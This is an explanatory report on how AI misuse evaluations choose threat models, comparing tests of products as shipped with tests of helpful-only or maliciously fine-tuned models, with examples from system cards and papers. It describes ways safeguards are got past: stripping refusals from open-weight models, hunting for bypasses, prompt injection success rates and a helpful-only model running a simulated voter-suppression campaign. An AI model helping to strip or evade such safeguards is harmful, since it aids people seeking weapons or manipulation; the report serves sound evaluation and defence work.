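# Realistic and worst-case threat models in evaluations of AI misuse

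## What misuse evaluations test and what counts as a safeguard

A misuse evaluation tests how much an AI system could help a person who intends harm. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and independent researchers run their own. The subjects range from biological weapons and hacking to fraud and political manipulation. The simplest format is an exam, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, all written by virologists with doctorates. Another format, the uplift study, measures uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the AI than without it. Researchers let one group of people use the model, keep it from another group, and compare how well the two do. Each format involves its own assumptions about the attacker, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for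 Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that evaluators should state them so that readers can scrutinise results and compare one system with another.

Results also depend on which version of a system the evaluator tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the models' abilities and safety tests published alongside them, gives an example. Anthropic's testers told the model to run a covert social media campaign, several weeks long, to depress turnout and enthusiasm for a particular candidate. On simulated platforms, the model could open accounts, post and track how its posts did, and it had to cope with account bans and rate limits. The fully trained version refused the task without any outside filter, since Anthropic ran the test without the extra safeguards of its finished products. The testers also gave the task to a helpful-only model,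 a version trained or altered so that it does not refuse harmful requests. On the hardest setting, its median score over eight runs was 29.5 out of 32, compared with 23.5 for the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5, a model from July.

The refusal is evidence that the model's training worked as a safeguard against a blunt, undisguised request. It doesn't show whether a patient attacker would have got through, or what that attacker would have gained. The score of 29.5 is evidence about the ability the refusal withheld, but it doesn't show how hard that ability is to reach or whether the campaign would have moved any voters. Claude itself played the audience, and the scores were so close to the top of the scale that the test barely distinguished between strong models. For both reasons, Anthropic called the result inconclusive against its own threshold, which concerns models that can run deceptive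 influence operations from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model is a stated set of assumptions about who the attacker is, what they want, what access they have to the system, how skilled they are, how much money and time they can spend, and what harm follows if they succeed.

The design of a misuse test depends on the attacker's access, skill, budget, time and aim, and on the harm being measured. Access might mean an ordinary subscription, a vetted account with looser filters, or a copy of the model on the attacker's own machines. Skill sets the baseline, since a working virologist may gain nothing from an answer that gets a beginner past the step where beginners usually fail. Budget and time determine how many attempts the testers should make and whether the test should include retraining the model. The aim determines what counts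 as success. A script that works one time in a hundred can be enough for a fraudster taking small sums from many people, but probably not for a thief targeting one company's payroll. The harm measured is often the marginal risk, which is the harm a system adds beyond what attackers can already do with other tools.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 sets out two threat models for chemical and biological weapons. In CB-1, the actor is a person or group with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who wants to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it. In CB-2, the actor is a well-resourced team that wants a new weapon and would otherwise have to recruit one of a handful of world-leading specialists. Anthropic's assessment of whether Opus 5 can help make such weapons depends on the actor. As a precaution, Anthropic treats the model as able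 to give significant help to the CB-1 actor, but it judged that the model could not stand in for the CB-2 specialist.

Neither definition specifies a deadline, a budget or a route of access. The route can be inferred only from the protections that Anthropic matches to CB-1. They suggest two routes, since classifiers that screen conversations in real time make sense against an attacker who has an account, and security controls make sense against one who tries to steal the model.

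### The layers of safeguard

A safeguard is anything that stops or limits harmful use. Developers apply several, at different points in the life of a model.

Developers can start by removing texts on dangerous subjects, such as weapons production, from the training data. The model may then never acquire the knowledge. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that this seems to work better against complex harms such as weapons development than against simple ones such as offensive text. The data sets are so large that developers can hardly be sure they have caught everything. Filtering can also weaken skills that have both good and bad uses, such as coding, which is valuable to customers and hackers alike.

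The next safeguard is training the model to refuse harmful requests. Developers train it on human ratings of its answers. They also use adversarial training, in which they write their own attacks and train the model to resist them. This training makes the model less likely to reveal harmful knowledge but doesn't remove that knowledge, and Bengio and colleagues note that attackers keep finding new ways to elicit it.

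Input and output filters are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that check what the user sends and what the model is about to return. Some developers also monitor the model's internal activity or its written reasoning. A filter can block an exchange or divert it to another model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters diverted queries on some sensitive topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and some of the diverted requests were harmless.

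The last layer works on accounts rather than single messages. The company logs use, looks for suspicious patterns, and warns or bans the users responsible. It can also decide beforehand who gets access. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which separates "robustness" from "trust-based access". Robustness means that malicious users cannot draw out the dangerous ability because the model refuses and resists attempts to get around the refusal. Trust-based access means that the people admitted will not cause the harm in question. A short test with a few hundred prompts reveals little about this layer, because a ban may come days after the conversation that led to it.

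Developers call stacking several layers of safeguards "defence in depth". If three layers each missed one harmful request in ten and failed independently, only one in a thousand would pass all three. Real failures are less independent. Bengio and colleagues point to research in which attacks designed to break each layer got through several of them.

### The model and the system around it

The model is the set of trained parameters, or weights. Users interact with the system, which is the model together with its standing instructions, filters, tools and account rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a system that combines a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and content monitors.

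Data filtering and refusal training shape a model's weights, while message filters and account rules operate on the company's servers. This difference matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Someone who downloads one avoids the server-side safeguards and can try to train away the refusals. Adding knowledge that the model never learned is harder, which is why Bengio and colleagues describe data filtering as a sturdier protection for open-weight models than methods that try to suppress knowledge after the model has learned it.

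One model can also be released as two products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) says that both products use the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while Mythos is for organisations that apply for access and pass verification. A finding about "the model" should therefore name the product tested. An evaluator who asks Fable a blocked question may also be grading a reply from Opus 4.8, because blocked queries can be diverted to that model.

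### Five versions an evaluator can test

Between the finished product and the least restrained model lie several stopping points. Five are common enough to need names.

1. The product with an ordinary user. Every safeguard is in place, and the tester asks for harmful things as a member of the public might. Anthropic came close to this when it put 300 prohibited election requests, based on patterns in real usage, to Fable 5.1 under the standing instructions of its chat product, claude.ai. All the responses were harmless.

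2. The product with a determined attacker. The safeguards are the same, but the tester rewords, persists and hunts for a bypass, which is any way of getting a safeguarded system to give help that it should refuse. In a companion test on elections, simulated users raised the pressure step by step over a conversation, and Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 88% of the time. That is still gentle treatment next to what a skilled person with a free month could try.

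3. The trained model without outside filters. The refusals remain, and nothing else stands in the way. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a set of 61 malicious requests in its coding tool, ten times each and without the extra production safeguards, and the model refused 90.3% of the time.

4. A helpful-only model. The refusals are gone too, or mostly gone. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, point out that no such version need exist at any stage of development, because a developer may train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time. The company then has to make one for the test.

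5. A model further trained for harm. In malicious fine-tuning, testers play the attacker and train the model further, both to remove its refusals and to raise its dangerous skills. This stands for what a capable group could do with an open-weight model or with stolen weights.

An as-shipped test examines the product under the safeguards and access conditions that a real user meets, whether that user is ordinary or determined. A safeguards-removed test uses a helpful-only or maliciously fine-tuned model to see what it can do. A test of the trained model without outside filters belongs in neither group, though it is easy to mistake for a test of the product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model, tested this way, had the lowest refusal rate for malicious agent tasks of the models compared. The test left out the production safeguards that customers encounter,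 so the refusal rate describes only one layer of protection and not what a customer could get from the product.

Companies' labels are a poor guide to what safeguards a tested model had. The September card at one point describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards", yet the model refused nine in ten malicious coding requests. The same card defines a helpful-only version as one without any safeguards, but describes the helpful-only version in the influence test as having "reduced harmlessness training". The refusal rate of the version tested is a better guide, if the company reports it.

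### Upper and lower bounds

Evaluators often describe a test with safeguards removed as a worst case and a test of the model as shipped as a realistic one. These descriptions rest on reasoning about bounds, which is easier to follow with some notation.

Let *C* be the most help the model could give on some harmful task, with no refusals and with perfect elicitation. Elicitation is the effort that testers make to get a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, training or computing time. Let *P* be the most help that any attack could draw from the product. The product is the same model behind barriers, so with equal tools *P* cannot exceed *C*. Evaluators know neither number. What they have is *p*, the help their own attacks drew from the product, and *c*, the score they got from the model with its safeguards removed. Testers can fall short of the best possible result but cannot beat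 it, which gives:

*p* ≤ *P* ≤ *C*, and *c* ≤ *C*

The as-shipped result *p* is thus a lower bound on what attackers could achieve, because an attack that nobody tried may do better. Bowen and colleagues likewise note that bypass techniques keep changing, so no tester can list them all. The success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Anthropic published results in July 2026 for prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, an attacker succeeded 3.1% of the time with one attempt and 20.0% of the time with fifteen. The attacks came from a fixed collection, and Anthropic warns that such collections can give a false sense of security, because a model may withstand the known attacks and fall to a new one.

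The safeguards-removed result *c* is harder to interpret because it is only the testers' estimate of the true ceiling *C*, the upper bound on what the product could give away. The estimate is sure to be high enough only if elicitation was complete. Suppose, with invented figures, that a helpful-only model scores 20 out of 32 because testers gave it clumsy tools. An attacker with better tools who gets past the product's refusals might reach 26, which is above the supposed worst case. Bowen and colleagues therefore say that such tests can only approximate the worst case, though they argue that companies should report results from both kinds of test. The estimate may also be too low because removing the refusals damaged the model's abilities, or because scores reached the test's maximum, as they nearly did in the voter-suppression test. For an open-weight model, the ceiling itself can rise,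 because an attacker can train the model in skills it lacked on release.

All of these bounds apply to how much help a model gives, which does not by itself determine how much harm results. For example, simulated voters may be easier to sway than real ones, so a high score could overstate the danger even when the evaluation did not elicit the model's full capabilities.

### Worst-case assumptions in computer security

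The habit of assuming a strong attacker comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knew everything about it except the key, and in 1949 Claude Shannon restated the rule as assuming that the enemy knows the system. Designs leak, so a defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance will eventually fail. A safeguards-removed test assumes an even stronger attacker, since Shannon's enemy still lacked the key, while a tester with a helpful-only model has no safeguards to get past. Later critics objected that real attackers use simpler methods. Ross Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993) examined how thieves stole from cash machines and found that they rarely broke ciphers and instead exploited banks' mistakes in installing and managing the machines. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), by Apruzzese and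 colleagues, made a similar objection to research on attacking machine-learning systems, which studies elaborate mathematical attacks while criminals get by with simple tricks. On that view, a fraudster who meets a refusal from the best model will probably not spend weeks defeating its safeguards if a weaker model without any can write the same script.

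## Choosing an attacker and a version of the system to test

An evaluator needs different tests for a fraudster who gives up at the first refusal and a spy who steals the model's weights. The evaluator can choose a test in four steps: name the decision that the result will inform, list the ways an attacker could reach the model, profile the attackers who might use each way, and test the version of the system that those attackers would end up with. In practice, the choice may depend instead on which version is available. When Bowen and colleagues surveyed the field in early 2025, government institutes and other outside evaluators mostly tested models with their safeguards on, possibly because they could not get any other version.

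### The decision and the routes to the model

Most misuse tests inform one of four decisions. Before opening a hosted product to the public, a company needs to know what misuse the product allows with its safeguards working. Before publishing a model's weights, it needs to know what anyone could modify the model to do. If it keeps the weights in its own data centres, it has to decide how heavily to guard them, which depends on what a thief would gain. The fourth decision is a regulator's finding, which may concern any of these situations. To judge whether safeguards are sufficient, a regulator needs results with and without them, and one draft of the EU's code of practice asked developers to make that comparison.

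Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, ties the choice of tests to how Meta plans to release a model. Meta typically tests a version without safeguards first, uses the result to decide what protections the model needs, and then assesses the risk that remains with those protections in place. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, gives both ratings for the model behind the Meta AI assistant. Muse Spark probably reached "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards, but its risk was rated "moderate or lower" as deployed in Meta AI.

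The two ratings are compatible because one describes the model and the other describes a chat product built on it. Meta reached the same pair of findings for a later variant, and the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* explicitly ties the lower rating to a chat interface within Meta AI. That rating would not apply if Meta published the weights. Meta's framework provides for an updated report when a model moves from a closed deployment to an open release.

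Once the decision is clear, the evaluator can list the routes an attacker might take. An attacker may try to talk a hosted chat product into helping. Some companies also sell a service that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own data, and an attacker can buy it. Weights can leak through a break-in or a dishonest employee, and anyone can download published weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns of a less obvious route, in which attackers study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

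People can often access the same model in several ways, and testing one reveals little about the others. According to Bowen and colleagues, Google's cloud platform let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 in early 2025 with no restrictions on the training data. Those customers could easily have trained away the model's refusals, however reliably the chat app refused harmful requests.

### Profiling the attacker

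*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, written mainly for developers who plan to publish model weights, describes an attacker by six attributes, each with four or five tiers. The table shows the lowest and highest tiers of each attribute and how the attribute changes a test.

| Attribute | Lowest and highest tier | What the evaluator adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types prompts into existing products; invents new AI methods | How hard testers push: rewording prompts at the bottom, retraining the model near the top |
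| Prior domain knowledge | Knows nothing relevant; has intuitive mastery | Which steps of the task to hand over in advance, because the attacker could do them unaided |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a tiny cluster; an institution of a hundred or more | Number of participants, division of roles, number of sessions |
| Operational infrastructure | Public resources only; large permanent facilities | The software and equipment supplied, with a stated reason for each |
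| Financial capacity | Under $1,000; over $10 million | The budget for computing and other costs |
| Time horizon | Under a day; over six months | Length of the test, including time to get used to the set-up |

A complete profile picks one tier per attribute, or a range where the evaluator is unsure. One of the taxonomy's two worked examples is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology who works alone in a shared university laboratory for one to six months with less than $1,000. This person already knows the biology, so the evaluator should test whether the model helps with planning and logistics, not quiz it on virology, and should recruit participants with doctorates rather than second-year undergraduates. The other example is a gang of five criminals with between $50,000 and $1 million, some skill with AI and a week at most. They know little about their target, so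 the test should measure how much the model speeds up their research over several sessions. The label "moderately capable actor" would fit both profiles, so it is too vague to guide the design of either test.

Companies' own descriptions are often just as vague. The taxonomy's survey of twelve developers' safety policies, current to April 2026, found one fairly full description, from the start-up Magic, of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million in computing. Other policies refer to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms, and some describe no attacker at all. DeepSeek and MiniMax, which publish their weights, had largely not taken part in the exercise. Without a defined attacker, testers have no basis for choosing basic settings. For example, a tester who doesn't know how long the attacker will persist can't say whether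 to count success within five attempts or within a hundred.

The evidence for the tiers is uneven. The financial tiers draw on forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, but nearly all of these cost less than $50,000, and few cases fall in the highest tiers. The time tiers combine how long American terrorists spent planning with how long hackers stayed inside a network before anyone noticed, which the taxonomy notes are different things. The taxonomy also covers only attackers' capabilities, and only for weapons and hacking, so anyone applying it to fraud has to add the attacker's goals.

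### Matching the version to the route

For hosted chat, the evaluator attacks the product as shipped, with at least the skill and time given in the attacker profile. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through such a test for an imaginary company. The attacker it assumes is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. The testers are on average more competent, have at least the same resources and earn large sums for getting past the safeguards. The company plots how many harmful requests each tester gets the model to fulfil against the hours spent evading safeguards. Such a curve is more useful than a refusal rate because the company can compare it with the time a novice would be willing to spend.

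Banning these testers would interrupt their work and make the results harder to interpret, so Clymer and colleagues handle bans separately. Testers keep their accounts but learn when they would have lost them, and the company adds a time penalty. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account. With this method, the test can cover account rules too.

A fine-tuning service needs a test that falls between testing the system as shipped and testing it with safeguards removed. A customer's training can weaken or remove the model's refusals, but the company still runs the model and can screen training data, filter messages and close accounts. Testers should therefore train the model through the service, as a malicious customer would, and then test what it will do with the company's remaining checks switched on. Bowen and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers easily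 got past the moderation on such services, so the results may be close to those for a helpful-only model.

Thieves get the bare weights, so a test of this threat should use the model with its safeguards removed. The taxonomy quotes the safety framework in which Google DeepMind reasons that actors with low to medium resources would gain the most from a model's help with weapons but are unlikely to mount a serious theft. The groups that could steal the weights are richer and more skilled, and may need less help. A test of how much stolen weights would help an attacker should therefore assume the thief's abilities rather than a beginner's. It doesn't measure how likely the theft is, since that depends on the company's security.

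### Why the two kinds of test converge for open weights

The most help an attack can get from a hosted product (*P*) may be far less than the most the bare model could give (*C*). Publishing the weights removes most of what keeps *P* below *C*. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that it had removed the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware (also published in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, 2026). Removing guardrails used to take time and deep expertise, and WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* describes how much more accessible it became in the months before that report.

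An attacker can remove a model's refusals without making it less capable. Bowen and colleagues altered five models from Meta's Llama 3 family so that they would stop refusing harmful requests. One of them, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, went from refusing 85% of the harmful requests in a standard set to refusing 6%. Its score on multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry stayed at 64%.

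An as-shipped test of an open-weight model therefore has to count altered copies as part of what the developer shipped. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, sort the people who might misuse such a model into four groups: ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and well-resourced actors comparable to the developer. A hosted service can try to keep some of these groups out, but released weights are available to all of them, and one group can share its altered copies with another. For example, a professional team can strip the safeguards and republish the model for ordinary users to download. For this reason, Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor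 could extract from it, and a hosted model by how it behaves as its provider runs it.

Realistic and worst-case attackers still differ for open-weight models, because adding dangerous skills to a model is harder than removing its refusals. The largest open models need substantial computing power and expertise even to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect their misuse to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many other users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to tamper with a model. A beginner using a copy with its refusals removed is therefore a realistic attacker, while a beginner using a copy that specialists have retrained for weapons work is a worst case, at least until somebody publishes such a copy. For open weights, a helpful-only test is close to the realistic one, and malicious fine-tuning, which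 OpenAI tried on its gpt-oss models before release, is the worst-case test.

Testing only the version the developer released may also mislead more as models grow. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compared Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with and without their safeguards and found that the difference in usable dangerous ability widened with size, plausibly because larger models have more dangerous ability for refusals to block. The measure is rough, since it multiplies how often a model answers dangerous questions by its score on harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. It overstates the danger if models do worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless ones. The models also had only ordinary refusal training. Safeguards that survived tampering would again make the realistic case differ from the worst case, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*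 (2026) notes that private companies currently have limited incentives to develop them.

### The case for testing both versions

The steps above often lead to testing more than one version of the system, and Bowen and colleagues argue that companies should, as a rule, report results with and without safeguards. Testing without safeguards shows whether the model has dangerous abilities, while testing with them shows whether the product reliably refuses dangerous requests. Each of the four possible combinations of these results has a different implication for release.

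| | Product refuses reliably | Product often complies |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous ability found | Hosted release may be safe with restrictions; keep the weights private and well guarded | No release of any kind until the safeguards are stronger |
| No dangerous ability found | Hosted and open release are both probably safe | Release may still be safe; strengthen the safeguards before a more capable model arrives |

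Either result alone leaves two cells possible. A company that knows only that its product refuses harmful requests can't tell whether publishing the weights would be safe, and a company that knows only that the model has dangerous abilities can't tell whether a hosted release would be safe.

Bowen and colleagues worked through an example with OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, all long since superseded. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' ability from their answers to about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which test hazardous knowledge but are mild enough that the models almost never refused. The two OpenAI models got 70 to 75% right, Claude 55% and Gemini 45%. To measure refusals, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, like those someone trying to make a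 chemical weapon might send, and kept the 39 that an automated filter classed as unsafe. GPT-4o complied with about 50% of these requests, and the other three models with 10 to 15%.

If a score above 60% on the chemistry questions counts as dangerous, GPT-4o has both dangerous ability and weak refusals, so OpenAI should have strengthened its safeguards before any deployment. o1 also has the ability but mostly refuses, which would allow a hosted release that keeps the weights private. Claude and Gemini score below the limit and refuse well, so they might be safe even as open-weight models. If the limit were 80% instead, no model would exceed it, and all four might be fit for release. GPT-4o's weak refusals would then be a warning about its successors rather than a reason to hold it back.

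The test results were the same in both readings, so the verdict on GPT-4o depended on where the limit was set, and the experiment gives no reason to prefer one limit to the other. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a summary of the work, calls its limits of 60% for accuracy and 20% for compliance arbitrary and purely illustrative. The sample is also small. Compliance of 10 to 15% means four to six answers out of 39, and five out of 39 is statistically consistent with a true rate from about 6% to 27%, a range that includes the 20% limit. The requests were also plain, with no attempt to bypass the safeguards.

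A larger study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), tested a model before and after its developer strengthened the safeguards. In the first round, 527 people without specialist knowledge drew up attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 67 experts assessed the plans against criteria fixed in advance. The developer then trained the model not to give the kinds of help that had caused concern and updated its content filter. In follow-up tests with the same criteria, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Keeping the criteria constant makes it easier to credit the improvement to the safeguards. However, nobody carried out any of the plans, so neither round shows whether they would have worked.

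Readers can make such comparisons only if they know which version produced which result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, calls for developers to state which safeguards were active for each model tested. Developers who remove safeguards instead of trying to bypass them should label the altered versions and show their results next to the safeguarded model's.

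### Objections to testing both, and to each kind of test

Bowen and colleagues argue for both kinds of test because evaluations should guide a company's planning as well as its release decisions. Refusals that nobody tested on a harmless model may fail on its more capable successor, and a company with strong refusals still has to prepare for someone getting past them. Some people think a release decision needs only one kind of test. Developers increasingly justify a release with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to operate in a given setting. On this view, the developer only has to show either that the model can't do the harm even without safeguards or that the safeguards hold.

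That reply concerns future models and contingencies, so it doesn't fully answer the objection as it applies to a single release. Proof that a model lacks a dangerous ability would cover every route to misuse, including theft, whereas proof that a product refuses covers only the hosted route, and only while the safeguards work. A developer with strong evidence of inability can therefore reasonably skip the second test for now, provided that its testers pushed the model hard enough, but one relying on refusals usually can't. Clymer and colleagues use results from both versions in their safety case for a hosted model with dangerous abilities, because they need to know how much danger the safeguards are preventing.

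A different complaint about worst-case tests is that they exaggerate the danger and delay useful systems. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations with too many conservative assumptions risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. Delay does harm, particularly with open-weight models, which let hospitals or security teams run AI on their own machines and let researchers inspect it. The complaint is fair when someone presents a helpful-only score as the risk from a hosted chatbot, but it is much weaker against the test itself. Meta used its finding of "high risk" for Muse Spark to decide which safeguards to build first, and still launched the model. When the weights are public, a score from a copy with its safeguards removed hardly exaggerates the risk. Estimating marginal risk as well as ability also helps prevent false alarms.

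Results from testing a product as shipped can become outdated. A product that withstood every attack in March may fail in April because someone posts a bypass online, and more people look for bypasses after launch. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose continued testing. Their hypothetical company pays testers to search for bypasses for months, offers rewards for them, buys cheap ones on the black market and commits to correcting a dangerous deployment within a month. They also simulated the sudden appearance of a bypass that worked on any request. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the company's limit, because a novice needs a long time to carry out a complex attack.

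They describe the underlying model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. The plan also depends on the harm being slow, and they leave fast harms as an open problem. For example, a fraudster who needs one persuasive script can use a new bypass the same afternoon. Results from tests with safeguards removed also go out of date, though usually less abruptly, because better tools and training methods let people get more from the same model. Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the affected tests whenever the training, tools or form of release changes materially.

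Retesting does less good once a model's weights are public, because the company can't recall the copies or patch them all. A company that keeps a model closed can still release the weights later. Some would conclude that no test is good enough to justify an irreversible release. The taxonomy cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told a Canadian parliamentary committee in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

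The best answer to this worry is to release in stages. Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners in controlled settings, then widened access and offered it as a hosted service. According to Tse and colleagues, it published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Staging gives the developer time to change its mind, but watching customers use a hosted version won't reveal what people could do with the weights. Someone still has to test a tampered copy before the last stage. Because even that test can't anticipate every later method, Tse and colleagues want a wider margin of safety for open releases, with lower dangerous-capability limits than for hosted models. A hosted model could then be cleared for release while an open-weight model with the same score is held back.

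## Testing a model with its safeguards removed

Testing a model without its safeguards usually starts with a helpful-only model. Testers obtain or make one, check that it is fit for testing, try to get its best performance, and compare the result with what human experts and other available models can do.

### How the test works

A developer can produce a helpful-only model by never teaching it to refuse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, used a version of GPT-4o made this way. The company left refusals out of the training examples and then trained the model to answer every query. Outsiders can't do that, because they start from a finished model that already refuses. They can retrain an open-weight model themselves to stop refusing, but for a closed one they need the developer's help. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a helpful-only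 version of GPT-6 Astra before launch, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Whoever holds such a copy has to guard it against theft.

The testers then check that the refusals are gone and that nothing else broke. They send the model harmful requests and count the refusals, which should be close to zero. They also give it ordinary exams and compare its scores with the original model's. If those scores have dropped, a poor result on a dangerous task may only reflect damage from removing the safeguards. The toolkit in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) also grades the quality of the writing, whether or not the content is true or appropriate, because a model can comply with every request and still produce nonsense.

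The next step is elicitation, in which testers give the model a web browser and other software, let it reason for longer, reword the instructions and allow repeated attempts. In malicious fine-tuning, they also train it on the harmful task or a similar one.

A score means little without a comparison. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%. Comparing a model with experts helps show whether it could replace advice that is hard to get, but it doesn't show what attackers would gain, because they may already have another model that does as well. To measure that gain, testers also need scores from the models attackers can already use, with their refusals removed too.

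### Which versions Anthropic and OpenAI test

Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 for chemical and biological weapons, published in September 2026, used more than one version of the model. The experts who tried to plan attacks with it, and the participants in uplift trials, generally used an earlier helpful-only snapshot. Several automated scores for known weapons also came from that snapshot, because refusals would have lowered the results. The automated tests for novel weapons used the final model. Anthropic calls the snapshot representative. The summary in the model's card says that every evaluation in the section used the final version, which contradicts the details given a page or two later.

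The influence-campaign tests use both versions too. In July, Anthropic found that the helpful-only Opus 5 fell well short of running a campaign alone.

OpenAI uses a different method for its "High" threshold in biology, which concerns help for novices who want to create known threats. It tests the safety-trained model and counts every refusal as a correct answer. The table gives Astra's results.

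| Test | Score as answered | Refusals counted as right | OpenAI's indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA (faults in published lab protocols) | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench (faults in unpublished protocols) | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The correction changes the verdict on one of the four tests. The tacit-knowledge test has 60 questions, so the scores correspond to 38 right answers and 16 refusals or deliberately incomplete replies. SecureBio leaves refused questions out when it scores its own tests. By that method, Astra would have got 38 out of 44, or 86%. This method assumes that the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused, which is doubtful if it tends to refuse the hardest or most dangerous ones.

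Counting refusals as right answers avoids that assumption, and the company doesn't have to make a helpful-only model. But the score becomes less informative as refusals rise, because a model that refused everything would score 100%. OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in Astra's corrected scores to safety training rather than new ability.

For the "Critical" threshold, which includes helping an expert develop a new kind of threat, OpenAI mostly adds a helpful-only version of the model to its tests. The two versions of Astra did about equally well. On a test of predicting how changes to a human protein affect its function, the safety-trained model scored 0.40 and the helpful-only one 0.35, against a threshold of 0.60. On a test about how viruses enter cells, they scored 0.42 and 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75. For the protein test, OpenAI reports the higher of the two scores, which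 is sensible because each score is only a lower-bound estimate of what the model can do.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Neither company's card describes training a model to be better at causing biological harm. OpenAI did this in 2025, before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models that August. When *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* appeared in March 2026, its authors knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

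*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect data on harmful skills, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI's researchers acted as the attacker, using the company's own best training methods.

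Wallace and colleagues call this adversary realistic, though their paper's title refers to the worst case. A well-funded laboratory could be such an adversary. A government could spend more, and most people who download the model could do far less.

The researchers first trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing requests. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to near 0%, while its scores on general benchmarks held up. For biology, they then trained it to answer questions from the field using a web browser. They added exercises in finding errors in laboratory protocols, because early versions lagged furthest behind experts at that task.

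OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with a helpful-only version of o3, a closed model it had rated below "High". Gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on the tacit-knowledge test but did worse on OpenAI's other biology tests. On a separate set of tests from SecureBio, the two models scored about the same on average. The retrained gpt-oss scored below the expert baseline for finding faults in protocols, even after training on the extra exercises.

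The released gpt-oss scored 0.0 on a set of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, only because it refused to answer. The experts' baseline is about 20%, and the model beat it after further training. Anyone who saw only the first score could have concluded that the model knew nothing about the subject.

Most of the gains in biology came from removing refusals and giving the model a browser. This suggests that an attacker with much less than a seven-figure budget could have obtained many of them. In biology, at least, a realistic attacker may have been nearly as capable as the worst-case one.

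The researchers also compared gpt-oss with three rival open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the most capable, but often by a small margin. It matched Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, scored slightly higher than DeepSeek on ProtocolQA, and was within the margin of error of all three on the long-form questions. It had a clear lead only on TroubleshootingBench, where the version without malicious training also led the three rivals.

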